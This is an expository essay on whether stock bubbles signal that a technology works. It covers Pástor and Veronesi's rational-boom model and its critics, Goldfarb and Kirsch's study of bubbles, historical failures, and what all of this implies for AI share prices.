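But much of the money in a bubble does not pay for research. Railway investors mostly paid for track, and engineers learn very little from building a second line between the same two towns. Other research that Morck cites found that even some R&D, in general machinery, had hardly any gap between private and social returns.

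The cost of a bubble depends heavily on debt. If investors lose only their own money, the damage is mostly limited to them, but if they borrowed it, their losses spread to banks and then to companies that had nothing to do with the bubble. Estimates of the cost of financial crises range from 2.4 to 20 percent of a year's output, with most near the low end. One bubble can also lead to another. Morck thinks the 2008 crisis may have grown out of the dot-com crash, because central banks often cut interest rates after a crash, which encourages people to borrow for property. If so, any assessment of the dot-com bubble's benefits should also count part of the cost of the 2008 crisis.

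Thompson's main worry about AI is that chips do not last. Cloud companies write them off over about five years, which he thinks may be generous, so a bankrupt company's chips will not serve the next generation as cheap fiber might. He hopes the lasting benefits will come from chip factories and, above all, electricity, because the AI boom has given companies a reason to build power plants after two decades in which American generation barely grew. Those plants would be useful regardless of how good AI is. Thompson writes that if AI did nothing except cause people to build a lot of new generating capacity, it would still have done "tremendous good for humanity".

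## Can a boom and crash occur without anyone misjudging the technology?

In most of the cases so far, investors lost money because they misjudged something, such as how quickly competitors would arrive or how much internet traffic there would be. Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, economists at the University of Chicago, think that prices can soar and crash even if investors make the best possible use of everything they know. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) describes an imaginary economy in which shares in a new technology collapse because the technology is succeeding. Prices equal fundamental value throughout, so the boom and bust is not a bubble.

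The article won a finance prize in 2025, and people have since used it to predict what AI shares will do. In March 2026, two other economists reran the model and found that the crash disappears if investors can choose when to adopt the technology.

### A technology on trial

The model has a large old economy, which uses existing methods, and a few tiny companies that use a new technology. If the whole economy adopted the technology, average productivity would change by an unknown amount ψ (psi), which could be positive or negative. Investors start with an estimate of zero for ψ and revise it as they watch the tiny companies.

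Adopting the technology immediately would be a gamble with no expected gain, so investors wait. Pástor and Veronesi compare this to dating before marriage, because adoption is irreversible and it pays to learn more first. To keep the mathematics manageable, they mostly assume that investors decide once, on a date fixed in advance, eight years after the technology appears. Investors adopt it if their estimate by then, written ψ̂, passes a threshold:

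ψ̂ ≥ −log(1 − κ)/A + ½(γ − 1)Aσ²

The first term on the right is the gain needed to make up for the capital that conversion uses up. κ is the share of the economy's capital used up, and A is roughly the number of years the economy will benefit from the gain. (Precisely, A = τ − (1 − e^(−φτ))/φ, where τ is the number of years left in the model and φ is how quickly productivity moves to its new average.) If conversion uses up 10 percent of capital and A is 18 years, the technology has to add about 0.6 percentage points a year just to make up for that capital.

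The second term compensates investors for risk. σ, the standard deviation of their beliefs about ψ, measures how unsure they still are, and γ measures how much they dislike risk. A appears again because nobody can undo the decision, so the economy would have to live with a bad technology for all those years. In Pástor and Veronesi's main set of assumptions, γ is 4, and eight years of learning reduce σ from 4 percentage points to about 3.5. The threshold is then about 4 percentage points a year, most of it compensation for risk.

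Under this test, investors would turn down a technology they expected to add 3 points a year, because it might turn out much worse. In the simulations, they adopt only about 2 percent of new technologies.

### Why good news can lower prices

Good news about the technology raises the share prices of companies already using it, because investors expect those companies to generate more cash. It also makes the whole economy more likely to adopt the technology, which lowers those share prices by changing the kind of risk the shares carry.

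While only a few tiny companies use the technology, its failure would cost an investor who owned hundreds of different shares very little. Once the whole economy depends on it, a disappointment would hurt almost every company at the same time, so the risk becomes systematic and owning more kinds of shares would not help. Because the shares would do worst when investors were already poorer, investors insist on a higher return for holding them and discount the companies' future cash flows at a higher rate.

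Suppose investors expect a share to make a single payment of $100 in ten years. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the share is worth $61. Good news then raises the expected payment to $120. If adoption is still unlikely, the discount rate stays at 5 percent and the share rises to $74. But if the same news convinces investors that adoption is coming, and they start to require a return of 8 percent, the share falls to $56.

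At first, good news raises prices because adoption is so unlikely that a little more good news barely changes its probability. As the decision on whether to adopt approaches, the discount rate matters more and prices fall. Pástor and Veronesi shortened the wait for that decision to six years to imitate the internet. Counting only the simulations that ended in adoption, the new companies' market value rose fivefold on average and then fell by half.

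The formulas show how strong the effect can be. Suppose one economy's estimate is just above the threshold on the day of the decision and another's is just below it. Investors in both expect practically the same cash from the new companies, which use the technology either way. Yet under the main assumptions, those companies' shares are worth about 80 percent less in the economy that adopts the technology.

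Investors in the model choose adoption even though it makes their own shares fall, because they care about how much they will eventually be able to spend, and adoption increases that on average. Pástor and Veronesi also worked out a version in which each company decides for itself. Prices still fall, because no company takes full account of the risk that its own decision creates for the others. In another version, workers end up with all the gains from the technology after a time, much as customers did in the story of the alchemist. The boom and bust is weaker under the same assumptions but still happens.

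### A pattern that appears only in hindsight

Investors in the model expect a fair return for the risk they take and never expect a crash. On average, they earn that return across all 50,000 simulated histories. The boom and bust appears only when Pástor and Veronesi select the histories in which the economy adopted the technology.

Selecting the histories that ended in adoption guarantees a run of good news, because the estimate could not otherwise have reached the threshold. It also guarantees that adoption went from very unlikely to certain, which drives up the discount rate. In the other 98 percent of histories, investors gradually lose interest, and the companies' valuations drift down without a boom. Historians who study railways and the internet make the same selection, since they already know that both succeeded. Investors at the time did not know, so they had no reason to sell at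 what turned out to be the peak. This fits Eugene Fama's complaint that people recognize most bubbles only in hindsight.

In *The AI boom*, a post on the European Central Bank's blog, Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026) cite the model to argue that share prices are likely to fall even if AI valuations are rational. But if rational investors thought a fall was likely, they would already have sold. At most, the model implies that prices will fall if AI goes on to transform the economy, which investors do not know in advance. The post also says that people can identify these patterns only with hindsight, which is hard to reconcile with its forecast.

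### Railroad and internet shares

Pástor and Veronesi tested the theory on American railroads from 1830 to 1861 and on the internet from 1992 to 2005. Their main measure was beta, which describes how strongly one group of shares moves with another. If railroad shares have a beta of 1.8, they tend to fall by 1.8 percent when other shares fall by 1 percent. If a technology's risk is becoming systematic, the beta of its shares should rise sharply and peak around the time of adoption. All share prices should become more volatile, and the new technology's shares should fall further than the rest.

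| | Railroads | Internet |
|---|---|---|
| Shares that stand for the new technology | Railroads on the New York Stock Exchange | Nasdaq |
| Beta | 0.2 in 1850, 1.8 in 1856 | 1.0 in 1997, 2.0 in mid-2002 |
| Volatility of these shares (per year) | 33.5% in 1857 | 11% in 1995, 47% in early 2002 |
| Volatility of other shares (per year) | 23.1% in 1857 | 8% in 1995, 21% in late 2002 |
| Fall in price | 58% from June 1853 to October 1857, against 34% for other shares | About three-quarters from March 2000 to October 2002, and much less for other shares |
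| Adoption date that fits the model | About 1857 | 2002 |

The railroad dates have some support from outside the stock market. American track grew from 9,021 miles in 1850 to 30,626 in 1860. In 1856, companies finished the first railroad bridge across the Mississippi and the Illinois Central, then the longest railroad in the world. It was far from obvious in the 1830s that railroads would win. Canals were cheaper for freight, and some skeptics thought sparks from engines would set fire to buildings and fields.

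The share data are much thinner. Before 1848, no more than five railroads had usable returns in any month, and in some months none did. Each estimate of beta uses only 36 monthly figures, so the margins of error are wide. There was also a financial panic in 1857, after an embezzlement at an Ohio insurance and trust company and the loss of a large amount of government gold at sea. Pástor and Veronesi correctly reply that share prices had started to fall before the panic, but overbuilding could also have caused the fall. It is also a possible cause of the crash in Britain in the 1840s, where Campbell and Turner found little evidence that systematic risk was to blame.

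The internet data are far better, but Pástor and Veronesi use their own theory to date adoption. In their model beta peaks at adoption, and Nasdaq's beta peaked in mid-2002, so they infer that large-scale adoption had become certain by then. Only 1.5 percent of American retail sales were online at the time, though shopping is just one use of the internet. Productivity growth did rise when the theory predicts, from about 1 percent a year in 2002 to 2.5 percent in 2004 and 2005. But growth in output per hour was slow for most of the following decade, which counts against the theory.

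Investors in Pástor and Veronesi's model put almost no money into the new technology before adopting it, so the model cannot explain why telecommunications companies laid so much unused fiber. Pástor and Veronesi accept that irrational investors may have contributed to the boom and crash. But they doubt that irrationality explains everything, because theories based on it usually give no reason for beta to rise.

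### Gutierrez and Ready's objection

Pástor and Veronesi's model assumes a fixed date for deciding whether to adopt the technology. They also solved it with investors free to adopt at any time, and reported that prices behaved very similarly. Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the original computer code and found that, under the main assumptions, share prices crash only if the date is fixed. If investors can choose when to adopt, prices rise steadily until adoption.

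The original article did not show this because, for the version with free timing, it plotted only the ratio of market value to book value (roughly, what a company owns minus what it owes). That ratio rises and falls, but it can fall while the share price rises. If a company's book value doubles from $10 to $20 a share while the ratio drops from 4 to 3, the share price rises from $40 to $60. In the model, the new companies have been unusually profitable by the time of adoption, so their book value is growing fast. The ratio falls because investors expect profitability to return to normal, not because of bad news.

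To explain why timing matters so much, Gutierrez and Ready derive an approximation for the share price P:

log P ≈ w × log(P if the economy never adopts) + (1 − w) × log(P if it adopts now)

The weight w is the fraction of the remaining time that investors expect to pass before adoption. Good news lowers w, which pulls the price toward its lower value by an amount that depends on how much w falls.

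Suppose, as before, that the shares would be worth 80 percent less with immediate adoption than with none. Just before a fixed decision date, the economy must adopt now or never, so w is the probability that it will not adopt. A small piece of good news could easily cut w from 70 percent to 30 percent, which would lower the price by about 47 percent. If the economy can adopt at any time, the same kind of news only brings adoption somewhat closer. If 20 years remain and investors now expect adoption in nine years instead of ten, w goes from 50 percent to 45 percent and the price falls by about 8 percent. Higher expected profits can easily make up for a fall of 8 percent, but hardly for one of 47 percent.

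Gutierrez and Ready tried 16 combinations of assumptions close to the original ones. Prices crashed in all 16 with a fixed date and in none with free timing. They produced a crash with free timing only by making investors extremely averse to risk and assuming that half of any change in profitability disappears within six months, compared with about two years in the original. Even then, prices crashed only for technologies at least four standard deviations better than investors had first expected, or about one technology in 30,000.

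This is a serious problem for the theory, because economy-wide adoption of a technology is rarely decided on a single day. A fixed date might suit a technology whose future depended on one court ruling, but no single event like that settled the future of railroads or the internet. Pástor and Veronesi suggest another version, in which companies face different costs and adopt the technology one after another. They expect prices to behave similarly, but by Gutierrez and Ready's reasoning, gradual adoption should spread the rise in the discount rate over many years.

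### Did profits rise while prices fell?

Gutierrez and Ready also point out that if the technology's success causes the crash, as the theory holds, share prices should fall while expected profits are still rising. This prediction is unusual because most other explanations of a crash involve bad news.

To test this on the dot-com crash, they took the 20% of Nasdaq companies with the highest share prices relative to sales at the end of 1996. They tracked these companies' return on equity, which is yearly profit divided by book value, using both actual profits and analysts' forecasts for the year ahead. By both measures, profitability fell along with share prices, and much further than at old-economy companies. In 2006, Pástor and Veronesi had already cited an "unprecedented decline" in the profitability of Nasdaq companies in 2000 and 2001 as a fundamental reason for prices to fall.

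A defender of the theory could answer that profit is a poor measure of productivity. Many owners of fiber-optic cable, for example, went bankrupt while internet traffic kept growing. But if profits collapsed, that is enough to explain why prices fell, and there is less need for a theory about systematic risk.

Gutierrez and Ready studied companies held by five large AI investment funds from October 2022 to December 2025. The companies' share prices and profitability rose together, and by much more than in the rest of the market. According to research they cite, about 70 percent of firms were already bringing AI into their work. They therefore argue that if the theory were right, AI shares should already have been falling while profits rose.

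This test is weaker than the one on the dot-com crash. Gutierrez and Ready admit that nobody can measure the probability of adoption precisely. Much of that 70 percent may still be the experimenting that comes before adoption in the model, because a firm can pay for chatbot subscriptions without irreversibly rebuilding itself around AI. AI shares fell sharply in November 2026, after these data end. That fall would support Pástor and Veronesi if forecasts of AI companies' profits kept rising through it and the shares' beta went up. If the forecasts fell too, it would look more like the dot-com crash.

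### Uncertain growth

Pástor and Veronesi make a separate, simpler argument that technology shares can be very expensive without being overpriced. In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (a 2004 working paper, published in a journal in 2006), they answer "not necessarily" and argue that investors should pay more for a company when they are less certain how fast it will grow.

If a share pays a dividend D that grows forever at rate g, and investors discount at rate r, the share is worth D/(r − g). Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applies this formula to a share that pays $1 a year, with a discount rate of 10 percent.

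| What investors believe about growth | Average growth | Value of the share |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 5% | 5% | $20.00 |
| 4% or 6%, equally likely | 5% | $20.83 |
| 1% or 9%, equally likely | 5% | $55.56 |
| 1% (60% likely) or 9% (40% likely) | 4.2% | $46.67 |

Average growth is the same in the first three rows, but the share is worth almost three times as much in the third as in the first because growth compounds. The share is worth $100 at 9 percent growth and $11.11 at 1 percent, so the good outcome adds far more to the $20 value than the bad outcome takes away.

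The same arithmetic can produce a crash. Suppose investors pay $55.56 and then learn that growth will be 1 percent. The share price drops by 80 percent, even though the buyers were right about the odds and had an even chance of nearly doubling their money. Prices would also swing a lot before anyone knew the growth rate. A slight loss of confidence, from the third row to the fourth, lowers the share price by 16 percent.

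The formula becomes unreliable when growth is close to the discount rate. Raising the optimistic growth rate from 9 to 9.5 percent would double the optimistic value to $200. No company can grow that fast forever, so in Pástor and Veronesi's full model, competition eliminates Nasdaq's extra profits after 20 years on average.

They used this model to value Nasdaq at its peak on March 10, 2000, when its companies traded at 8.55 times book value. In one example, investors require shares in general to return 3 percentage points a year more than safe investments, and they expect Nasdaq companies' return on equity to be 3 points higher than that of other companies. If investors were certain of this extra profitability, Nasdaq would be worth only 4.87 times book value. The model's valuation rises to the actual 8.55 if their uncertainty about it has a standard deviation of 3.38 points.

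Almost any price looks reasonable if we can assume as much uncertainty as we like, so Pástor and Veronesi checked their figure against volatility. Uncertainty of 3.38 points implies that Nasdaq's volatility should have been about 47 percent a year, and actual volatility was between 41 and 47 percent. With no uncertainty, the model gives only about 25 percent.

This makes the argument more convincing, but prices also swing wildly when investors are carried away, so high volatility does not rule out a bubble. The expected profits are also questionable. At the end of 1999, Nasdaq companies earned a return on equity of 10.0 percent, compared with 18.6 percent for companies on the older exchanges. Investors had to expect this gap to close and then reverse. Analysts did predict much faster earnings growth for Nasdaq companies, but their forecasts may have been part of the mania. Even in this model,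 it was hard to justify the prices of Amazon and Priceline, which were losing enormous amounts relative to their size.

Pástor and Veronesi claim that the prices of the late 1990s can be explained without irrationality, not that investors were fully rational. Their argument at least fits what happened to profits. Investors were unsure how profitable Nasdaq companies would become, and prices fell after bad news in 2000 and 2001. Gutierrez and Ready's objection does not affect this explanation, which they describe as a different way for prices to rise and fall.

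### What is left for AI?

Nobody knows how profitable AI companies will be in 20 years, so the argument about uncertain growth applies to them at least as well as it did to Nasdaq. Beltratti and Bezzecchi (2026) use it in *AI, the market, and the value of possible worlds* to warn against simple comparisons between AI valuations and those of the dot-com years. If they are right, AI shares could be worth today's prices and still lose most of their value when investors learn more. The fall would reflect bad news about profits, which could come from competition or costs as easily as from disappointing AI systems.

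Advisor Perspectives predicts, based on Pástor and Veronesi's work, that AI companies' price-to-earnings and similar ratios will fall as AI's economic importance becomes clearer. Gutierrez and Ready's results are compatible with that prediction, but these ratios can fall without a crash if profits catch up with prices.

There is much less support for the more striking idea that AI shares might crash because AI is succeeding. Gutierrez and Ready accept that a technology's risk becomes more systematic as it spreads, which fits the rising betas of railroad and internet shares, but they think this happens too gradually to cause a crash. Optimists therefore cannot treat a collapse in AI shares as a sign that AI is about to transform the economy.

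## How often do bubbles form around technologies that fail?

Writers who argue that a bubble can form around a good technology usually point to railways or the internet. Both examples are sound, but people remember them partly because the technologies succeeded. Historians write fewer books about inventions that came to nothing, so writers are less likely to compare AI with them. Drawing conclusions from the cases that lasted while overlooking the ones that disappeared is called survivorship bias.

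Wang and Chen, for example, compare AI with railroads, electricity, radio, automobiles, personal computers, telecommunications, the internet and cryptoassets. Seven of the eight changed everyday life, and only the effect of cryptoassets is much disputed. *General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles* (Hirano, Kishi and Toda, 2025) begins with a similar list, which even includes the British bicycle mania of the 1890s because the air-filled tire later mattered to cars and aircraft. If these lists were a fair sample, they would suggest that bubbles hardly ever form around technologies that fail.

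To know what we can infer about a technology from a bubble, we need to know how often bubbles form around technologies that succeed and around those that fail. Researchers have counted bubbles among the successes, but nobody seems to have done the same for the failures. Goldfarb and Kirsch use racehorses to explain why both counts are needed. If every Triple Crown winner ate more oats than vegetables, that would not show that oats make horses fast, because the horses that finished last may have eaten oats too.

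### Fifty-eight innovations

Goldfarb and Kirsch found no earlier study that systematically compared bubbles with cases where a bubble might have formed but did not. They therefore studied 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, including some that nobody speculated in. They took the innovations from research on long economic waves, the tradition of Schumpeter and Perez.

No database covered early share prices for many of these technologies, so Goldfarb and Kirsch sometimes had to build their own. For the telephone, they searched old Boston newspapers and found that shares in the American Bell Telephone Company rose from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883, then fell to $150 by the summer of 1884. By the late 1880s they were back above $200. Goldfarb and Kirsch leave open whether this was a bubble.

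They look for large rises and falls in share prices within a moving seven-year window, and require a bigger swing for shares that are normally volatile. They call this a boom and bust, and count it as a bubble if many novice investors were entering the market at the time and an identifiable story about the technology was circulating. They use the 58 cases to identify four factors that make a bubble more likely.

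| Factor | What it means | Where it was present | Where it was weak or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Nobody knows which companies will profit, or how | Radio in the early 1920s, when stores broadcast to attract shoppers and manufacturers broadcast to sell sets | The telephone, once the Supreme Court had upheld Bell's patents |
| Pure plays | The public can buy shares in companies that depend on this one technology | Tesla, for electric cars | Technologies developed inside large, diversified companies |
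| Narratives | A story leads many investors to expect the same future | Aviation, where 127 share offerings followed Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic | Polyester and the laser |
| Novice investors | Many buyers are new to investing, or to this kind of investment | The dot-com boom | Electric lighting in Cleveland, which local business leaders financed |

Merchant applied these factors to AI. Goldfarb and Kirsch's basic finding is that some major innovations had bubbles and others did not. Insulin, for example, worked very well, especially for children with diabetes, and they found no speculation in it.

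The study is partly circular, because Goldfarb and Kirsch include stories and novice investors in their definition of a bubble, so both are bound to appear when there is one. It would be more impressive if the factors predicted booms and busts in general. Goldfarb and Kirsch tested them on 30 more recent technologies, including personal computers and laparoscopic surgery. The Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* (2019) reports that the factors helped in every instance. The book makes the weaker claim that the factors change the odds of a bubble, and it discusses technologies that didn't have bubbles even though the factors suggested they should.

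Their method also leaves out overpriced shares that never crash. "For us, it's not a bubble if it doesn't pop," Kirsch told Federal News Network. He said that in several cases where he and Goldfarb expected a bubble, the technology or industry "sort of bailed out those early investors". As he remembered it, television shares rose steeply but did not fall much, because the business soon did well. The book's chapter summary does report a mild boom and bust in television, so it was a borderline case. If a technology's success can spare investors who overpaid from losses, a count of crashes will miss some of the overpricing around successful technologies.

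### The same lamps in London and Cleveland

One of their cases comes close to an experiment. In April 1879, the inventor Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve arc lamps, which make light by passing electricity across a gap between two carbon rods. People could see the light for miles. Cleveland had no bubble. A few wealthy local investors funded the Brush Electric Company, and its shares were seldom traded. About forty dubious promoters tried to sell shares in other lighting companies there, but there is little sign that they raised much money.

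London had a bubble in electrical companies in 1882. The Anglo-American Brush company sold rights to use the Brush lighting system in different parts of Britain, which led to new companies known as "little Brushes". In the first five months of the year, new British electrical companies registered with permission to raise £9 million. Then in mid-May, the value of Anglo-American Brush fell by £600,000 in three days of trading.

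Goldfarb and Kirsch attribute the difference mainly to the stock exchanges. London's exchange charged lower commissions than New York's, accepted small companies, and settled trades once every two weeks, so people could buy shares they could not afford and hope to sell them before payment was due. New York's exchange settled trades the next day and excluded small companies. Two cities are a small sample, and they differed in other ways. But people in both were buying the same lamps, so the quality of the lamps cannot explain why only one city had a bubble.

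After the shares collapsed, London stayed dark well into the 1890s, although electric light was already in use in Paris and New York. Parliament, encouraged by the gas companies, had passed a law that held back electric lighting. A Londoner who saw only the collapse and the unlit streets might reasonably have thought that electric light was a failure.

### Three-quarters of major innovations had a bubble

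In *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), Alina Sorescu and three colleagues looked at 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. They tested whether, after each innovation went on sale, the shares of the companies behind it rose rapidly and then fell. They found bubbles in 73 percent of the cases, or about 37.

The bubbles were larger when the innovation was more radical, when it was more visible to the public at launch, and when it stood to gain from products that other companies would make for it, as a phone gains from apps. So among these innovations, bigger bubbles tended to accompany bigger technical advances. Investors who bought at the beginning of the bubble and held until the end of the crash beat the market on average, but this result does not apply to those who bought at the top.

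The 73 percent figure is the share of major innovations that had bubbles, not the share of bubbles that formed around successful technologies. The researchers chose innovations that had turned out to be major, so the figure would be the same whether a thousand failed technologies had also had bubbles or none had. *Two Centuries of Epochal Innovation and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the study, was even more selective, starting from a census of only 16 innovations that the researchers considered epochal.

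Goldfarb and Kirsch's sample includes some disappointments, such as the hovercraft and the rotary engine. Mazda put rotary engines in its cars for decades, but they never replaced the piston engine. But Goldfarb and Kirsch too chose technologies that were thought to be important, so their sample contains few outright failures.

### How far should a bubble lower our confidence?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much depends on the missing rate. Suppose that before looking at share prices, we are 80 percent confident that a technology works. We put the probability of a bubble at 70 percent if the technology works and 100 percent if it fails. The 100 percent figure favors the inference from high prices to weak technology as much as possible.

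Now imagine 100 technologies like this. Eighty of them work, and 56 of those have bubbles. Twenty fail, and all 20 have bubbles. That makes 76 bubbles, and 56 of them, or 74 percent, surround a technology that works. In symbols,

P(works | bubble) = (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.56/0.76 ≈ 0.74

Seeing the bubble has lowered our confidence that the technology works only from 80 percent to 74 percent, because a bubble was likely either way. A bubble is only about 1.4 times (1/0.7) as probable if the technology fails as if it works, a number called the likelihood ratio.

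If bubbles form around only 35 percent of technologies that work, the likelihood ratio doubles to about 2.9. Then 28 of the 80 successes and all 20 failures have bubbles, so our confidence that the technology works falls to 28/48, or 58 percent. That is a much larger drop, although the technology is still more likely to work than not.

If we replace the invented 70 percent with the 73 percent that Sorescu and her colleagues found, the answer is still about 74 percent. But they define a bubble broadly, as any rapid rise and fall. The rate among successes should be lower under a stricter definition, such as one that requires foolish investors, so we also keep the 35 percent case. No study gives a rate for failures, so the table includes several possible rates, all with a starting confidence of 80 percent.

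| Chance of a bubble if the technology fails | Confidence after seeing a bubble, if 73% of successes have one | Confidence after seeing a bubble, if 35% of successes have one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 74% | 58% |
| 73% | 80% | 66% |
| 40% | 88% | 78% |
| 10% | 97% | 93% |

A bubble should raise our confidence that a technology works if bubbles are more common around technologies that succeed than around those that fail. This may well be true of inventions in general, because most failed inventions never reach the stage where the public can buy shares in a company developing them, and a bubble requires such shares. Cold fusion, for instance, collapsed too quickly to get that far. If all we knew about an invention was that there was a bubble in its shares, we could infer that it had already got further than most.

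AI companies were raising billions of dollars and serving hundreds of millions of users before most people started to worry about a bubble, so AI should be compared with technologies that got about as far and then failed, rather than with inventions that never left the laboratory. Bubbles are probably common among those failed technologies, perhaps as common as among successful ones, in which case a bubble would be very little evidence about whether AI works. Nobody has compiled a list of such failures.

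The answer also depends on what "works" means. Tests have already shown that AI systems can do some useful things, so starting at 80 percent makes little sense for that claim. A less settled claim is that AI will become as capable as investors expect, and for this we might start at 50 percent. If AI falls short of those expectations, its shares are almost certain to have been too expensive, so it is quite realistic here to assume that failure always comes with a bubble. If AI meets them, its shares can still be too expensive because of competition, costs or delays. If the chance of overpricing in that case is 70 percent, seeing a bubble lowers our confidence in the claim from 50 to 41 percent. If the chance is 35 percent, our confidence falls to 26 percent.

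A bubble can be fairly strong evidence that a technology will disappoint the people who paid for it. But a technology can easily disappoint them, because that depends on how much they were hoping for.

### Two theories with opposite answers

Economists have models of bubbles that could, in principle, supply the missing rate. Two recent ones give opposite answers.

In the model of Hirano and colleagues, a bubble forms because a technology is working. Young people buy shares to save for old age, then sell them to the next generation. While the technology is spreading, it raises some people's productivity much more than others', so the money available to buy shares grows faster than dividends. Share prices also grow faster than dividends, and part of each price comes to depend on resale. Everyone knows that this will end, but not when. Once the technology matures and its benefits even out, the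 bubble collapses, but what people have learned stays useful.

If bubbles could form only in this way, a bubble would be very good evidence in the technology's favor. But the result depends on strong assumptions. In the main version, investors must be only slightly averse to risk, with a risk-aversion coefficient below 1. Pástor and Veronesi used 4.

In *Herding Through Booms and Busts*, Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023) model investors who cannot tell how good a new technology is. Each has some private information and watches what the others do. If the early information is too optimistic, investors see others investing, take this as a good sign, and invest as well. The boom and bust arises when the technology is unproductive, so in this model someone who saw such a cycle could infer that the technology had failed. The cycle is mainly in investment and output, but the same sort of imitation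 could easily push up share prices.

The two models disagree even though both assume that investors are rational. Each describes one way a bubble or boom can happen, but neither estimates how often it happens that way. To find that out, we would have to search the historical record for technologies that failed.

### Bubbles around technologies that disappointed

Some bubbles have formed around technologies that failed. In 1687 the sea captain William Phips brought more than £200,000 of treasure back to England from a Spanish wreck in the Caribbean, and made his backers rich. Inventors soon patented "diving engines" for reaching other wrecks, and in the early 1690s they sold shares in companies that planned to use the engines. The companies recovered very little. Daniel Defoe, who later wrote *Robinson Crusoe*, lost money in one. In *An Essay upon Projects* (1697), he described how shares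 in patents and engines were "blown up by the air of great words" to £100, then sank to £12 or £8 and finally found no buyers.

Promoters had exaggerated what diving engines could do, as an observer might have inferred from those prices. But the equipment had some use. The astronomer Edmond Halley, who had a diving company of his own, spent over an hour and a half on the seabed in a diving bell with four other people, about 60 feet down. Finding a wreck full of silver within reach was much harder. Phips had relied mostly on divers who held their breath, so his success was never good evidence for the engines. The slump of the mid-1690s also ruined companies that made linen, whose usefulness was not in doubt, so a company's collapse did not by itself show that its technology had failed.

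The atmospheric railway of the 1840s is a better-documented disappointment. Engineers laid a pipe between the rails and fitted the front carriage with a piston that ran inside it. Steam engines beside the track pumped air out of the pipe ahead of the train, and the pressure of the air behind pushed the piston along. The trains needed no heavy locomotive and ran fast and quietly. But the arm that joined the piston to the carriage ran through a slot along the top of the pipe, and a leather flap had to seal the slot after each train passed. The leather dried out, froze and leaked.

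Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the most famous engineer in Britain, persuaded the South Devon Railway to adopt the atmospheric system. The railway began carrying passengers with it in September 1847 and abandoned it a year later, having lost several hundred thousand pounds. According to the company's accounts, an atmospheric train cost about 37 pence a mile to run, against 16 pence for a steam train. A short atmospheric line near Dublin kept running until 1854, so the system could move trains, but not cheaply or reliably enough to compete.

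Share prices would not have helped predict the atmospheric system's failure. Investors were buying shares in railway companies, so they could not easily bet on the system alone. In the crash that followed the mania of the 1840s, shares in companies that used ordinary locomotives fell too. Robert Stephenson, the leading locomotive engineer, had doubted the system since 1844, when he examined the line near Dublin and calculated what it would cost to run. He had a stake in locomotives, but anyone could check his calculations.

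Other technologies worked well until something better replaced them. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) gives the example of canals, which railroads made redundant, and adds that the same could happen to large language models. If it did, investors in language models might lose everything because AI had improved.

The clearest recent case of a high valuation resting on a technology that did not work is Theranos, which the host of the Federal News Network interview raised with Goldfarb and Kirsch. The company claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger, and investors valued it at about $9 billion in 2014. Its machines could not do this, and a court later convicted its founder of fraud. Theranos never sold shares on a stock exchange, so it would fall outside both studies whatever years they covered. Its valuation was still high in October 2015,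 when The Wall Street Journal began to report that the machines did not work, and collapsed afterwards.

| Technology | Could it do the job? | Why its backers lost money |
|---|---|---|
| Diving engines, 1690s | Partly: people could breathe under water but rarely found treasure | It fell far short of the promise |
| Atmospheric railway, 1840s | Yes, with frequent breakdowns | Uneconomic |
| Canals | Yes | Superseded by railways |
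| Theranos blood tests | No | The technology did not work |

Only Theranos failed outright, the way cold fusion did. A larger collection would no doubt include more such failures, and four cases picked because they were interesting can't show how often such failures occur. But they suggest that "it failed" is often too simple a description, even of technologies that lost their backers a lot of money.

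### The AI boom of the 1980s

AI has been through a smaller boom and bust before. The leading product of the early 1980s was the expert system, a program that reasons from hundreds or thousands of if-then rules, which programmers wrote by interviewing human experts. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to check that customers' orders included all the right parts. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* reports that XCON was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. It also reports that the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, then shrank as many companies failed to deliver on extravagant promises.

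Expert systems could do some narrow jobs well. But their rules were expensive to write and had to change whenever the business did, and the systems lacked the common sense to handle situations their programmers had not foreseen. Promoters who had promised machines with the general judgment of a doctor or an engineer were badly wrong about what the systems could do, and anyone who inferred from the bust that these promoters had exaggerated would have been right.

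The hardware companies, by contrast, failed because computers in general improved so quickly. Many AI researchers programmed in the language Lisp, and firms such as Symbolics sold expensive computers designed to run it. These machines were excellent, but by about 1987 ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun could run Lisp nearly as fast for much less money, and the market for the specialized machines collapsed. Symbolics went bankrupt in 1993.

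The bust was a poor guide to what AI would do later. Many people concluded that the whole field had been oversold, and companies avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for years. But a few researchers kept working on neural networks, which learn from examples rather than from hand-written rules. A well-known paper on how to train them appeared in 1986, in the middle of the expert-systems boom, and today's language models come from this research. Hardly anyone was investing in neural networks at the time, so neither the boom in expert systems nor its collapse revealed much about them.

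### Self-driving cars

According to Maryland Today's *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, an interviewer asked Goldfarb whether any new bubbles were forming when his book with Kirsch came out in February 2019. "Certainly in machine learning," he replied, and gave self-driving cars as his example. Their supporters had said for years that everyone would soon be riding in one. But the chief executive of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, had recently said he doubted they would ever work in all situations, and Goldfarb noted that they were having great trouble with bad weather.

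He was early, but right about the shares. TuSimple, which was developing self-driving trucks, went public at $40 a share in April 2021, and by the end of 2022 its shares were worth less than $2. Aurora, which was working on both trucks and cars, went public at about $10 a share in November 2021 and finished 2022 at about $1.20. Argo AI, which investors had valued at over $7 billion, closed in October 2022 when Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it.

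Many people took this as evidence that the technology did not work. In October 2022, Bloomberg Businessweek ran an article headlined *Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere*. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, was more careful, saying that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were "a long way off". His claim was as much about money and timing as about what the cars could do.

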